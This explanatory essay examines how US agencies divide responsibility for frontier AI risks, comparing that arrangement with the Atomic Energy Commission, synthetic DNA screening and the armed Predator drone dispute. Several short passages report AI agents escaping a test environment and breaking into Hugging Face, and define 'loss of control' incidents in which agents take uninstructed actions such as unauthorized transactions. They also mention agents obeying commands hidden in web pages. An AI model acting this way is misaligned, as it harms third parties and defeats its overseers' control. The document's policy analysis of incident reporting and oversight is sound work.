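# Who in Government Is Responsible for the Risks of Advanced AI

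## What it means for a government agency to own a risk

In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The government did not commission these models and does not own them. It has split the work of managing their dangers among the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the Treasury, the intelligence agencies and several White House offices. Presidents assigned most of this work through orders and memoranda, and changed the assignments several times between 2023 and 2026. CNN's Hadas Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that Congress debated AI without passing a general law to regulate it, and that there was little consensus in the White House on who is ultimately responsible for overseeing AI within the executive branch.

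### Whom a developer must call

Suppose a laboratory finds in testing that its new model can guide a moderately skilled person through building a biological weapon. Or the model leaves its closed test environment and starts working on somebody else's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whom must the laboratory call, and which official must then act?

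Three agencies have partly addressed the case of the runaway model. On October 16, 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement agency), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for handling incidents while training or testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a developer should first meet its existing legal reporting duties, including cybersecurity reports to CISA and law enforcement. It should then voluntarily share the details with two AI centers, Commerce's testing center (by then named CAISSI) and a security center at the NSA.

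The White House has used stronger language. A week before the practices came out, its new Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, told developers that reporting was mandatory. The statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The task force's reported charter includes, among its subjects for study, whether the law should require laboratories to notify the government at all (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The task force then told Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, to design a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). As of November 30, companies still decided how, when and what to report, according to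 *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

Existing arrangements cover the biological case less well. A model that answers a tester's question about a pathogen has done what the tester asked, and no one's computer has been harmed, so the October practices do not clearly apply. The natural agency to report this to is CAISSI. According to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, CAISSI has voluntary agreements with the frontier developers and a mandate to lead evaluations of dangerous capabilities, including biological ones. But CAISSI is not a regulator, and receiving the report would not give it power to hold the model back. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed a government office to receive such reports and compared possible hosts for it, including Commerce's export-control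 bureau.

At a workshop in May 2026, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defined incident reporting as a formal notification to "a designated government body or authority". Under that definition, incidents can be reported only after someone has designated a body or authority to receive the notifications.

### Owners, leads and coordinators

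A *risk owner* is the agency or official that is assigned to manage a risk, has the means to do so, and must answer for failure. Two other roles look similar from outside but involve less responsibility.

A *lead agency* is the one that a law or order names to direct the others on some task. The agency may not be given the resources to do this. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that the government make Commerce's testing center the interagency lead for AI risks, and separately recommended giving the center enough funding for the job.

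A *coordinator*, or "czar" in Washington usage, is a White House official who brings agencies together but usually cannot command them or spend their money. Being responsible for coordination is narrower than being responsible for the risk itself. The standard example is the National Cyber Director, a post that Congress created in 2021. According to Lawfare, the office rests on the premise that somebody in the White House should be responsible for coordinating cyber policy when a risk cuts across agencies and sectors.

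Full ownership of a risk has six elements. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) holds all six for aviation safety, an ordinary case that illustrates each one.

1. Mandate, meaning that a law or order gives the task to a named body. Congress charged the FAA with the safety of civil aviation.
2. Legal authority, the power to make others comply. The FAA can ground a whole type of aircraft, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019.
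3. Information, which has to arrive even when the company would rather not send it. Manufacturers must report certain failures and defects to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that they have occurred.
4. Expertise. FAA engineers and test pilots examine new designs, though the agency delegates a good deal of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees.
5. Money. Congress funds the FAA's inspectors and certification staff every year.
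6. Answerability, the duty to explain a failure and bear the consequences. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Congress summoned the FAA's leaders to testify and in 2020 rewrote the law on certifying aircraft.

The 737 MAX also shows that an owner can fail badly. Ownership settles in advance who has the job and must explain what went wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that they will do the job well.

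An agency can have some elements of ownership without the others, so it helps to check each one separately. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) compares CAISSI with the federal agency for car safety, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and in November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials told the news agency that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office as well. CAISSI therefore has expertise and a mandate to test but very little else, and it has become unclear whose orders it takes.

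### How a weapons program creates an owner

The Defense Department's purchasing process settles who owns the risks of a new missile, because each step records a person's name on a document.

A military service writes a requirement that states what a missile must do and under what conditions. Congress funds the missile through a budget line and can ask about that line every year. The Department of Defense appoints a program manager, who answers for cost, schedule and performance. The government signs a development contract that lets its officials inspect the work, see test data and withhold payment. Testers outside the program manager's chain of command judge whether the missile works. Since 1983 the law has provided for a director of operational testing who reports to Congress as well as to the secretary of defense. Under department safety rules, the program manager may accept lesser hazards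 that the engineers could not remove, but only more senior officials may accept more serious ones. The official who accepts a hazard signs for it, so an investigator can identify that person if the missile later explodes on its launcher.

Civilian development has none of these. No military service wrote a requirement for Claude or ChatGPT, so no government specification lists what the model must never do. Because investors and customers pay for the work, Congress has no budget line to question or cut. The developer runs the tests, and government testers take part only if it agrees. The manager works for the company and answers to its board.

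The contract is the only piece that seems to remain, since the Defense Department buys access to finished models. But a customer's contract is much weaker than a development contract, because it covers the use of a product that already exists and the supplier can refuse the terms. Anthropic refused to remove the safeguards that kept the military from using its models in autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded in early 2026 by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, Gold reports, and a federal court later ruled against the designation while a related case continued. This was a dispute between a buyer and a seller, and it gave nobody in the department the task of making the model safe.

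### Four kinds of danger

"AI risk" covers dangers different enough that the right agency for one may be useless for another.

Misuse for cyberattack means a person uses a model to find flaws in software and break in through them. This danger shaped most of the American arrangements of 2026. In April of that year, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too good at finding and exploiting such flaws to release publicly, and the White House turned to the problem within weeks.

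Dealing with the misuse of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons requires different knowledge and, very likely, different agencies. Horizon points out that the current leading players are in that position because of AI's cyber capabilities, and that a comparable jump in biological capabilities, which some expect and many doubt, would bring in offices that normally handle biological incidents.

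Model theft means that a foreign state or a criminal group copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or imitates the model by training another one on its answers (distillation). Theft can also increase the danger of misuse, because a thief can run the stolen model without the developer's safeguards.

Loss of control means that the AI system itself crosses limits its operator set. The October practices define this as an agent taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. National Law Review explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies count the agent as instructed and treat the event as misuse. A single event can be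 both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, as when a runaway agent breaks into another company's network. Some control incidents involve no hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorized financial transactions and unauthorized movements of physical machinery.

In a September 2026 essay quoted in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar list: loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism. He added serious economic disruption, which raises separate questions for different agencies.

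### Which US bodies hold a piece

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, and a companion memorandum on national security assigned many of the current tasks. The order set up voluntary government access to frontier models before release. The partial claims below come mainly from Horizon's guide.

- Commerce tests models through CAISSI and controls exports, a power that it used in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to a frontier model.
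- Defense buys AI for the military, funds research on it and writes the rules on autonomous weapons.
- The NSA, which is part of Defense, decides which models have cyber capabilities serious enough for the executive order to cover, and helps willing companies guard against theft.
- The intelligence community, under the Director of National Intelligence, collects and analyzes information on foreign AI.
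- Homeland Security, through CISA, defends civilian federal networks and advises 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, with about a third fewer staff than a year before.
- Energy has 17 national laboratories, with supercomputers, classified facilities and deep knowledge of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.
- Treasury protects the financial sector and leads a new clearinghouse for software flaws that AI helps to find.
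- The National Science Foundation funds research, including work with the Defense Department's research agency DARPA on the AI Forge initiative.
- The White House science office (the Office of Science and Technology Policy) advises on how to measure models' cyber capabilities and helps plan the government's computing supply.
- The National Security Council staff traditionally coordinates questions of this kind, but has no role under the executive order.
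- The National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the order's drafting, with a staff of a few dozen.

A list like this one goes out of date quickly. Six months before Horizon compiled its guide, for example, Treasury had almost no role in AI policy.

### Gaps and overlaps

A *gap* is a danger that nobody has the task of managing. For example, California law requires AI companies to report safety incidents within 15 days, but Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* explains that the law did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in because the agents broke loose in an evaluation phase designed to elicit bad behavior.

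An *overlap* is a danger that several bodies are assigned to manage. Testing models before release is an obvious example in Washington. Some officials want the NSA to do it, while others told Gold that only Commerce's center has the right staff. Commerce officials have argued that moving the work into the intelligence community would make companies less willing to cooperate voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic negotiating over their releases with many agencies, which sometimes disagreed with each other.

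Closing a gap takes someone with the power to create a task, usually Congress or the president. Resolving an overlap takes someone with authority over all the agencies claiming the risk, who can choose one or at least decide which goes first. An overlap may not need fixing if one agency catches what another misses. But it becomes a jurisdictional gap when each agency does its own part and nobody answers for the whole. This can be hard to spot from outside because so many people are visibly working on the risk. AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* offers a workable check, which is to ask "who decides, on what evidence, with what notice, and with what recourse". Congress has a similar problem, because an agency that answers to several committees may not fully answer to any of them. After the November 2026 elections, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a select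 panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### The case against a single owner

Many serious people think it is a mistake to look for one agency to own the risks of AI. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or software, and no single department is responsible for software. On this view, bank examiners should handle AI in banking and medical regulators should handle AI in medical devices, because judging the harm takes knowledge of the field more than knowledge of the model.

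Both recent administrations have argued against leaving AI to a single institution. The White House (2024) said in its memorandum on AI and national security that the use of AI "cannot be relegated to a single institutional silo". CNN reported that the Trump administration's March 2026 framework advised Congress to rely on sector regulators rather than a single rule-making body. Jay Clayton has argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws, backed by the Justice Department and other agencies, can already deal with AI harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

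The argument for dividing ownership of AI risks among agencies depends mainly on where a danger starts. If a bank connects a careless agent to its payment system, the bank's regulator is well placed to stop it, and the argument looks right. It looks much weaker for a model that escapes during training, or one whose weights a foreign intelligence service steals, because the model hasn't yet entered any sector and no sector's regulator has a reason to oversee the laboratory. Liability law also helps less in these cases, since it mostly works after the damage. The 2024 sentence concerned how national security agencies use AI, so one can accept it and still want somebody to answer for what happens inside the laboratories.

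Clayton also compared AI with aviation, where, he said, the country "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". The comparison is good, but it doesn't clearly support his side. In 1958 Congress made one agency responsible for air safety, and at first that agency also had a duty to promote the industry. Congress removed that duty in 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed 110 people.

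## Who took charge of atomic energy and of synthetic DNA

In 1954 Congress told one agency both to promote civilian nuclear power and to keep it safe, the same arrangement it made for aviation. Nuclear power grew out of a technology that the government had invented, paid for and owned outright. Synthetic DNA, by contrast, came from universities and companies, and customers had been buying genetic sequences made to order for years before any federal agency advised the sellers on what to check. Frontier AI also developed outside the government, but people who want a strong federal owner for it often cite atomic energy as a precedent.

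### A state monopoly

The Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 and spent around $2 billion on it. Companies such as DuPont built and operated the plants as contractors, but the government owned the uranium, the plutonium and the bombs. After the war, many people outside the government, including scientists from the project, wanted independent control over the technology, according to Legal Authority's *Atomic Energy Act*.

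In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress put a new five-member Atomic Energy Commission in charge of atomic energy. The president appointed the members with the Senate's consent and could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The military kept some influence, because an officer headed the weapons division and a committee from the War and Navy Departments could take disagreements with the commission to the departments' secretaries, who could take them to the president.

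The Act made it illegal for anyone but the Commission to own a plant that produced fissionable material, meaning mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, except for research facilities too small to make a bomb's worth in a reasonable time. All fissionable material in the country became the Commission's property, including anything a private laboratory later made lawfully. The Commission could distribute material for research or medicine, but never enough for a weapon, and it had to take the material back from anyone who broke its safety rules. Its production contractors had to file reports, admit inspectors frequently and follow its safety regulations. In the same law, the U.S. Congress (1946) revoked existing patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and compensated the owners.

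The Act controlled information just as strictly. It created a category called restricted data, which covered the manufacture of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and the use of that material for power. Such information is often called "born secret" because it was automatically secret from the moment it existed, unless the Commission released it. Read literally, the rule applied even to a physicist with no government job who worked out such information at home.

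Congress also set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the Commission. Stanford University's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* describes the committee's task as continually studying the Commission's activities and the problems of atomic energy. The Commission had to keep the committee fully and currently informed. Oversight therefore fell to a single committee, which could summon the one agency in charge if something went wrong.

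The monopoly had an early exception. From the Eisenhower administration onward, the armed forces took custody of nearly every weapon in the stockpile but needed presidential authority to use one, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

### Private reactors and the split of 1974

The complete monopoly lasted eight years. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device. The encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Acts* explains that after the test, extreme secrecy no longer seemed to serve a purpose and the United States needed allies. Republicans, who held the majority on the joint committee, had always favored private ownership of nuclear facilities.

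The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed companies to build and own reactors if the Commission licensed them, but not to own the fuel. The government kept title to all "special nuclear material", the new name for fissionable material, and private ownership of it became legal only in 1964. The act also provided for construction permits, the revocation of licenses, hearings, and judicial review. The government therefore came to rely more on licensing and less on ownership to control civilian reactors.

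The Commission now had to persuade electricity companies to build reactors and decide whether those reactors were safe enough. Doing both soon proved difficult. In 1956 the Commission's own safety advisers reported that they lacked the information to be sure that a reactor proposed near Detroit would not endanger the public. The Commission withheld the report from the public and granted the construction permit. The next year Congress required the Commission to publish such reports. In 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted, but no one was injured.

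By the early 1970s the conflict was public. At hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the Commission's own laboratories said they doubted the emergency cooling systems of reactors the Commission was licensing. In 1974 Congress abolished the Commission and divided its work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over research, development and weapons, and in 1977 it became part of the new Department of Energy, which still owns the national laboratories. The joint committee also ended in 1977.

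### How DNA screening began as advice

No agency ever took charge of synthetic DNA in this way. A customer sends a company a genetic sequence, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus chemically, showing that DNA synthesis might be used to make weapons. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactions by companies and the government. Private groups wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s. In 2009 leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol. The government had not yet offered any guidance specific to DNA synthesis companies, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

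The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its guidance in 2010 as voluntary best practice. The draft, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), cited a presidential directive on biodefense and section 301 of the Public Health Service Act, which covers conducting and supporting research. Neither gave the department power over companies that sell DNA, which is why the guidance was only voluntary. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) revised the document and added best practices for everyone involved in ordering and handling the material, but following it was still optional.

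The government lacked regulatory power over synthetic DNA, so the White House science office (OSTP) used federal research funding to impose a requirement without a new law. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had told the office to act, partly because of fears that AI would help people design pathogens. The announcement of OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) mentions only encouraging suppliers to screen, but their customers had an obligation. According to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the preparedness office of HHS, anyone who took federal money for life sciences research could buy synthetic DNA, or a machine for making it, only from suppliers that followed the framework.

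A rule of this kind is as easy to remove as to create. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, and on May 5 he signed Executive Order 14292, which told the science office to revise or replace the framework. The replacement arrived 15 months after its deadline. In the meantime, Epstein and colleagues wrote, the path forward was uncertain.

Because funding conditions would not reach research without federal money, the May 2025 order called for legislative proposals within 180 days to deal with it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed this step in its *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking the science office what additional statutory authority it needed from Congress. That month the heads of several leading AI companies signed an open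 letter calling for mandatory screening. In July the White House issued a separate policy under the May 2025 order on dangerous gain-of-function research (work that makes a pathogen more harmful). According to Jones Day (2026), the policy acknowledged that "additional statutory action is required" to stop such work at all US entities.

### Following one order

The replacement framework came out on November 5, 2026, and takes full effect in October 2027. A customer might want a gene from the smallpox virus after that.

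ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that scientists have already published the virus's sequence, so the customer can copy the relevant part. No agency has to approve this. A laboratory with federal life sciences funding must buy from a certified supplier. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that a violation can mean immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility, and that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. If investors pay for the laboratory, the policy does not restrict where it buys.

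When the order reaches a certified supplier, the supplier must verify the customer and run any order of 50 or more nucleotides (genetic letters) through screening software that NIST has verified. The software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, so a smallpox gene should produce a match. But a supplier needs certification only to sell to federally funded customers. One that sells only to private buyers can skip the check and save money. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, calls the existing arrangement an honor system and warns that suppliers who skip screening may win the order.

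If the software flags the order, the supplier investigates and decides whether to fill it. Under the new policy, verified screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The FBI can investigate a suspected crime, but it has no general power to make an uncertified supplier screen orders or disclose what it sold.

Some older powers apply when genetic material is shipped. HHS and the Department of Agriculture regulate who may possess listed pathogens and toxins, and their rules extend to genetic material that can by itself produce certain infectious viruses, which a single smallpox gene cannot do. Commerce requires licenses to export some genetic material from dangerous pathogens, but these don't cover domestic shipments. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted Congress to clarify whether the pathogen statutes, or similar ones, authorize regulating DNA synthesis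 itself.

A customer with a benchtop synthesizer can print DNA inside the laboratory and may not need a supplier. The November policy requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about the many machines already in use, which the policy doesn't cover, according to reporting by *Science* that 王 (2026) summarizes in Chinese in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. In the same reporting, Kevin Esvelt of MIT added that an attacker could buy many pieces shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. Esvelt's objection is getting stronger, because new techniques for assembling genomes from short fragments have made the screening of gene-length orders insufficient by itself, as Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) report in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They work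 for Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, and they could find nobody anywhere who worked full-time on securing benchtop machines.

### The six elements side by side

| Element | Atomic Energy Commission, 1946–1954 | Synthetic DNA, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | One statute covered research, production, materials and weapons | The White House science office sets policy, NIST verifies screening, and funding agencies apply the conditions |
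| Legal authority | Ownership, licenses and criminal penalties | Conditions on federal research money, plus older rules on listed pathogens and exports |
| Information | Contractors had to report and admit inspectors | Certified suppliers must report flagged orders, and others need not |
| Expertise | The laboratories and staff of the Manhattan Project | Mostly in companies and universities, with a growing role for NIST |
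| Money | More than $1 billion a year by the early 1950s | NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding" |
| Answerability | Five removable commissioners and a dedicated joint committee | Grant recipients can lose their funding, but no official answers for the whole |

The DNA column has improved since 2010, when it would have been nearly empty. Drew Endy of Stanford told *Science* that moving from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, although he doubted that NIST would get the money to do a large job on a short schedule. The last row hasn't improved much. It still has a jurisdictional gap, because an uncertified supplier could sell a dangerous sequence to a privately funded customer in 2028 even if every federal body in the table did its part.

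Congress could close most of this gap. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill by Senator Tom Cotton that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening by gene synthesis companies, whoever their customers are. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants the final law to have Commerce write the rules and NIST test the software. That would give one department a mandate and legal authority over the whole domestic market. It would not cover foreign suppliers that sell to foreign customers, and about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk.

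### Scarce materials and copied files

The control over atomic energy that Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 depended on physical facts as much as on the statute, so a similar statute might not give an agency the same control over AI. Producing enough uranium or plutonium for a bomb took enormous plants, and the government already owned all the American ones. Plutonium also can't be copied, and inspectors can weigh a stockpile, notice that some is missing and look for it.

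A thief who copies a model's weights, by contrast, leaves the original in place, so the owner may never know, and a second thief can copy them from the first. A developer can also publish the weights. ChinaTalk notes that China's AI industry leans toward open-source models, which makes model-level safeguards harder to impose. A law making all frontier weights government property would change who could sue over a copy but wouldn't recover it.

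In this respect weights are closer to atomic secrets than to atomic material, and the secrets leaked. Spies inside the Manhattan Project passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, which tested its first weapon in 1949. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It won a temporary order, then dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. The legal status of being "born secret" could not keep an idea from spreading. Control of the material worked much better, and a country that knew how a bomb worked still had to produce the fuel.

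Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of them, only a handful of companies can make them, and large data centers are hard to hide. A government that wanted to know who was training frontier models could start by counting chips. But the comparison fails in two ways. Companies around the world already own these chips and use them for ordinary business, whereas in 1946 there was hardly any private nuclear industry to take over. And a bomb always needs fissile material, while running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Controlling chips is therefore most useful before a model exists, and less useful once someone has copied it.

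DNA synthesis may be a better guide for AI than atomic energy. Because the information is public and private companies make the DNA, policy has concentrated on the step where a design becomes a physical object. The equivalent for AI would be duties on the companies that train models and those that supply computing power, without government ownership of either. The DNA case also shows that if the government can require checks only as a condition of its funding, this approach will miss customers who don't receive that funding.

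### What the Commission kept quiet

Critics of putting one agency in charge can also cite the atomic case. The Atomic Energy Commission made bombs, promoted reactors, set radiation limits and decided what the public could read about all three. In April 1947 one of its officials told staff to keep secret any document about human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. For years the Commission also told people living downwind of its Nevada test site that fallout posed little danger to them.

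Uranium miners fared worse. The Act required licenses for uranium ore only after "removal from its place of deposit in nature". The Commission concluded that it had no authority over conditions inside the mines, even though it bought the ore and could have required ventilation in its contracts. Public Health Service doctors began studying the miners in 1950 and found a rising number of lung cancers, which they linked to radon gas. The Labor Department, not the Commission, set the first federal radon limit for the mines, in 1967. The Commission had all six elements but still left a gap in jurisdiction, and it had a reason to do so, because safer mines would have made uranium slower to produce and more expensive. In 1990 Congress apologized to the miners and the people downwind and created a fund to compensate them.

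The joint committee should have caught some of this. But its members had built their positions through their work on atomic energy and, according to Stanford University's summary, played a significant role in encouraging its peaceful uses. A committee devoted to one technology can become attached to it while learning a great deal about it.

This history is strong evidence against having one body build a technology, judge its safety and classify the evidence. It is weaker evidence against having a single regulator. The NRC kept the power to license reactors but not the duty to promote them, which removed the most obvious conflict of interest. Even so, the presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident concluded that the new agency, as then organized and staffed, could not do its job properly. Dividing the work among many agencies does not protect against regulatory capture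 either. No agency has ever been in charge of DNA screening, and the suppliers wrote the first common protocol. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) still lists regulatory capture among the field's main policy challenges.

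## Why agencies claim or avoid new tasks: the armed Predator drone

The Atomic Energy Commission bought uranium ore for years while denying that it had any authority over the air in the mines. An agency that simply wanted to grow would have claimed that authority. Political scientists have studied such choices since the 1960s, and several concluded that agencies care less about size than about control over their own work.

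### Four theories of what agencies want

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison 1968) explains the American blockade of Cuba three times, using a different model each time. The first model treats the government as one person weighing costs and benefits. The second treats it as a group of large organizations following established routines. The third, which became known as bureaucratic politics, treats a decision as the result of bargaining among officials who hold different jobs and have different things to lose, so the resulting policy may be one that none of them wanted.

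In his account, officials wanted a U-2 spy plane to photograph western Cuba in October 1962, where Soviet missiles might shoot it down. Both the Defense Department and the CIA wanted to fly the mission. The Defense Department argued that the pilot should be in uniform. The CIA replied that this was an intelligence operation and that its own U-2s were better equipped. The plane flew ten days after the decision to send it, though bad weather caused part of the delay.

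In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974), Halperin explained such fights by an organization's "essence", its dominant group's view of what its missions and capabilities should be. For the Air Force this was pilots flying combat aircraft, and for the CIA's clandestine service it was recruiting foreign agents. An organization fights hardest for work close to its essence. It neglects other work or gives it away, unless that would let a rival into its territory.

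James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) starts from the agency head's point of view. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) says that in Wilson's account executives guard turf and autonomy, while managers and front-line staff have other incentives, so a problem can end up with nobody handling it. An essay on Wilson in Law & Liberty likewise says the general impulse is toward autonomy more than growth. An executive who wants autonomy should look for tasks that nobody else performs, avoid tasks far from the agency's main mission and distrust joint ventures. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, long kept the FBI out of narcotics enforcement. Wilson also described "learned vulnerabilities", mistakes so damaging that an agency organizes itself to avoid repeating them. One such mistake was the CIA's plots to kill foreign leaders, which Senate investigators exposed in 1975. President Ford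 banned political assassination the next year.

Zegart's *Flawed by Design* examines how agencies begin. Established departments have the expertise and staying power to weaken a new competitor while Congress is still designing it. The Navy, War, State and Justice departments did this to protect their own intelligence services, and the CIA was created in 1947 without the legal authority to do its assigned job. The National Security Council staff also started weak and became powerful only because later presidents exploited loopholes in the founding law.

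Each theory implies a different rule for new tasks.

| Theory | Tasks an agency should seek | Tasks an agency should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Allison | Those that give its officials a say in decisions they care about | Those that make it pay for somebody else's decision |
| Halperin | Those close to its essence, even expensive ones | Those far from its essence, even if Congress offers money |
| Wilson | Those with no rival and visible successes | Joint ventures, and those whose failures bring lasting blame |
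| Zegart | Those within the powers it won at its founding | Those that need powers its rivals kept from it |

These rules are easy to fit to past cases, because someone who knows the outcome can usually find an interest that explains it. Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond concluded in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992) that all three of Allison's models needed substantial reformulation. They complained that the bureaucratic politics model included almost every variable that might matter.

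### Who would pay

By early 2000, American intelligence sometimes knew where Osama bin Laden was, but not reliably enough for the president to launch cruise missiles at him. The 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat*, the sixth chapter of its 2004 report, says the military's Joint Staff suggested watching him with the Predator, a small unmanned Air Force plane that sent back video. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, brought the CIA and the Pentagon together. The two agencies argued at length about who should pay, until the White House imposed a cost-sharing agreement under which the CIA paid for a 60-day trial.

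The Predator first flew over Afghanistan on September 7, 2000. Ten of its 15 trial missions succeeded, and two of them filmed a tall man in white who analysts thought was probably bin Laden. The drone was unarmed, but when the Air Force began work on arming it, Clarke saw a way to find bin Laden and strike him with the same aircraft.

The argument about money then started again. A Predator cost about $3 million, and the CIA could perhaps borrow some from the Air Force, but it was unclear who would pay if one crashed. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, thought the CIA should, and the CIA disagreed. On July 11, 2001, the deputy national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, ordered both sides to agree on sharing the costs by August 1 and to deploy Predators capable of carrying weapons by September 1. His order failed to settle the matter, and his superior, Condoleezza Rice, eventually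 had to intervene.

The Defense Department spent around $300 billion that year, so it could afford to lose a drone. More likely, both sides understood that paying for the plane would make it harder to say the operation belonged to somebody else. The CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, nearly said so in writing when he returned one of Hadley's memoranda with a note questioning whether to make such an investment before anyone had decided to fly an armed Predator.

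### Who would fire, and who would take the blame

George Tenet, the head of the CIA, doubted that he should operate an armed Predator. He asked who would be in the chain of command, who would take the shot, and whether the country's leaders were comfortable with the CIA acting outside normal military control. Two senior CIA officials said that either of them would happily pull the trigger. Tenet was appalled and told them that neither they nor he had the authority to do so.

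On August 1 the Deputies Committee, made up of the second-ranking officials from each agency, concluded that the CIA could lawfully kill bin Laden with the drone because a strike would be self-defense and would not violate the ban on assassination. But the deputies left their superiors to decide who would pay, who would authorize a strike and who would fire the missile. The Defense Department's representatives took no position on these questions.

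An agency that flew the Predator could be blamed if the plane was shot down. The Taliban had already sent fighter jets after one in 2000, and Cofer Black, who ran the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, warned against letting them parade "a charred Predator in front of CNN". He wanted to keep the plane out of Afghanistan until it was armed. Military officers on the Joint Staff shared his concern, and Rice and Hadley went along with them. A strike could also kill the wrong person or revive the accusations of 1975. But if nobody flew the plane and al Qaeda attacked, many people would share the blame.

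### The meeting of September 4

The Bush administration's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group for national security, first met about al Qaeda on September 4, 2001. Black had told Tenet beforehand that the principals would have to decide whether Rice, Tenet, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld or someone else would give the order to fire.

They discussed whether that authority should go to the CIA or the Defense Department, but left the question open. Secretary of State Colin Powell supported the armed Predator but doubted that bin Laden was such an easy target. Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill worried about trying to kill an individual. General Richard Myers, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed the drone's value for surveillance, which might make larger air strikes possible. Rice concluded that the country needed the armed version but that it wasn't ready. She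 thought the military could consider it among its other options, and the CIA should consider flights for reconnaissance only. Tenet put off his answer on those flights, consulted his staff, and then told the CIA to go ahead with them.

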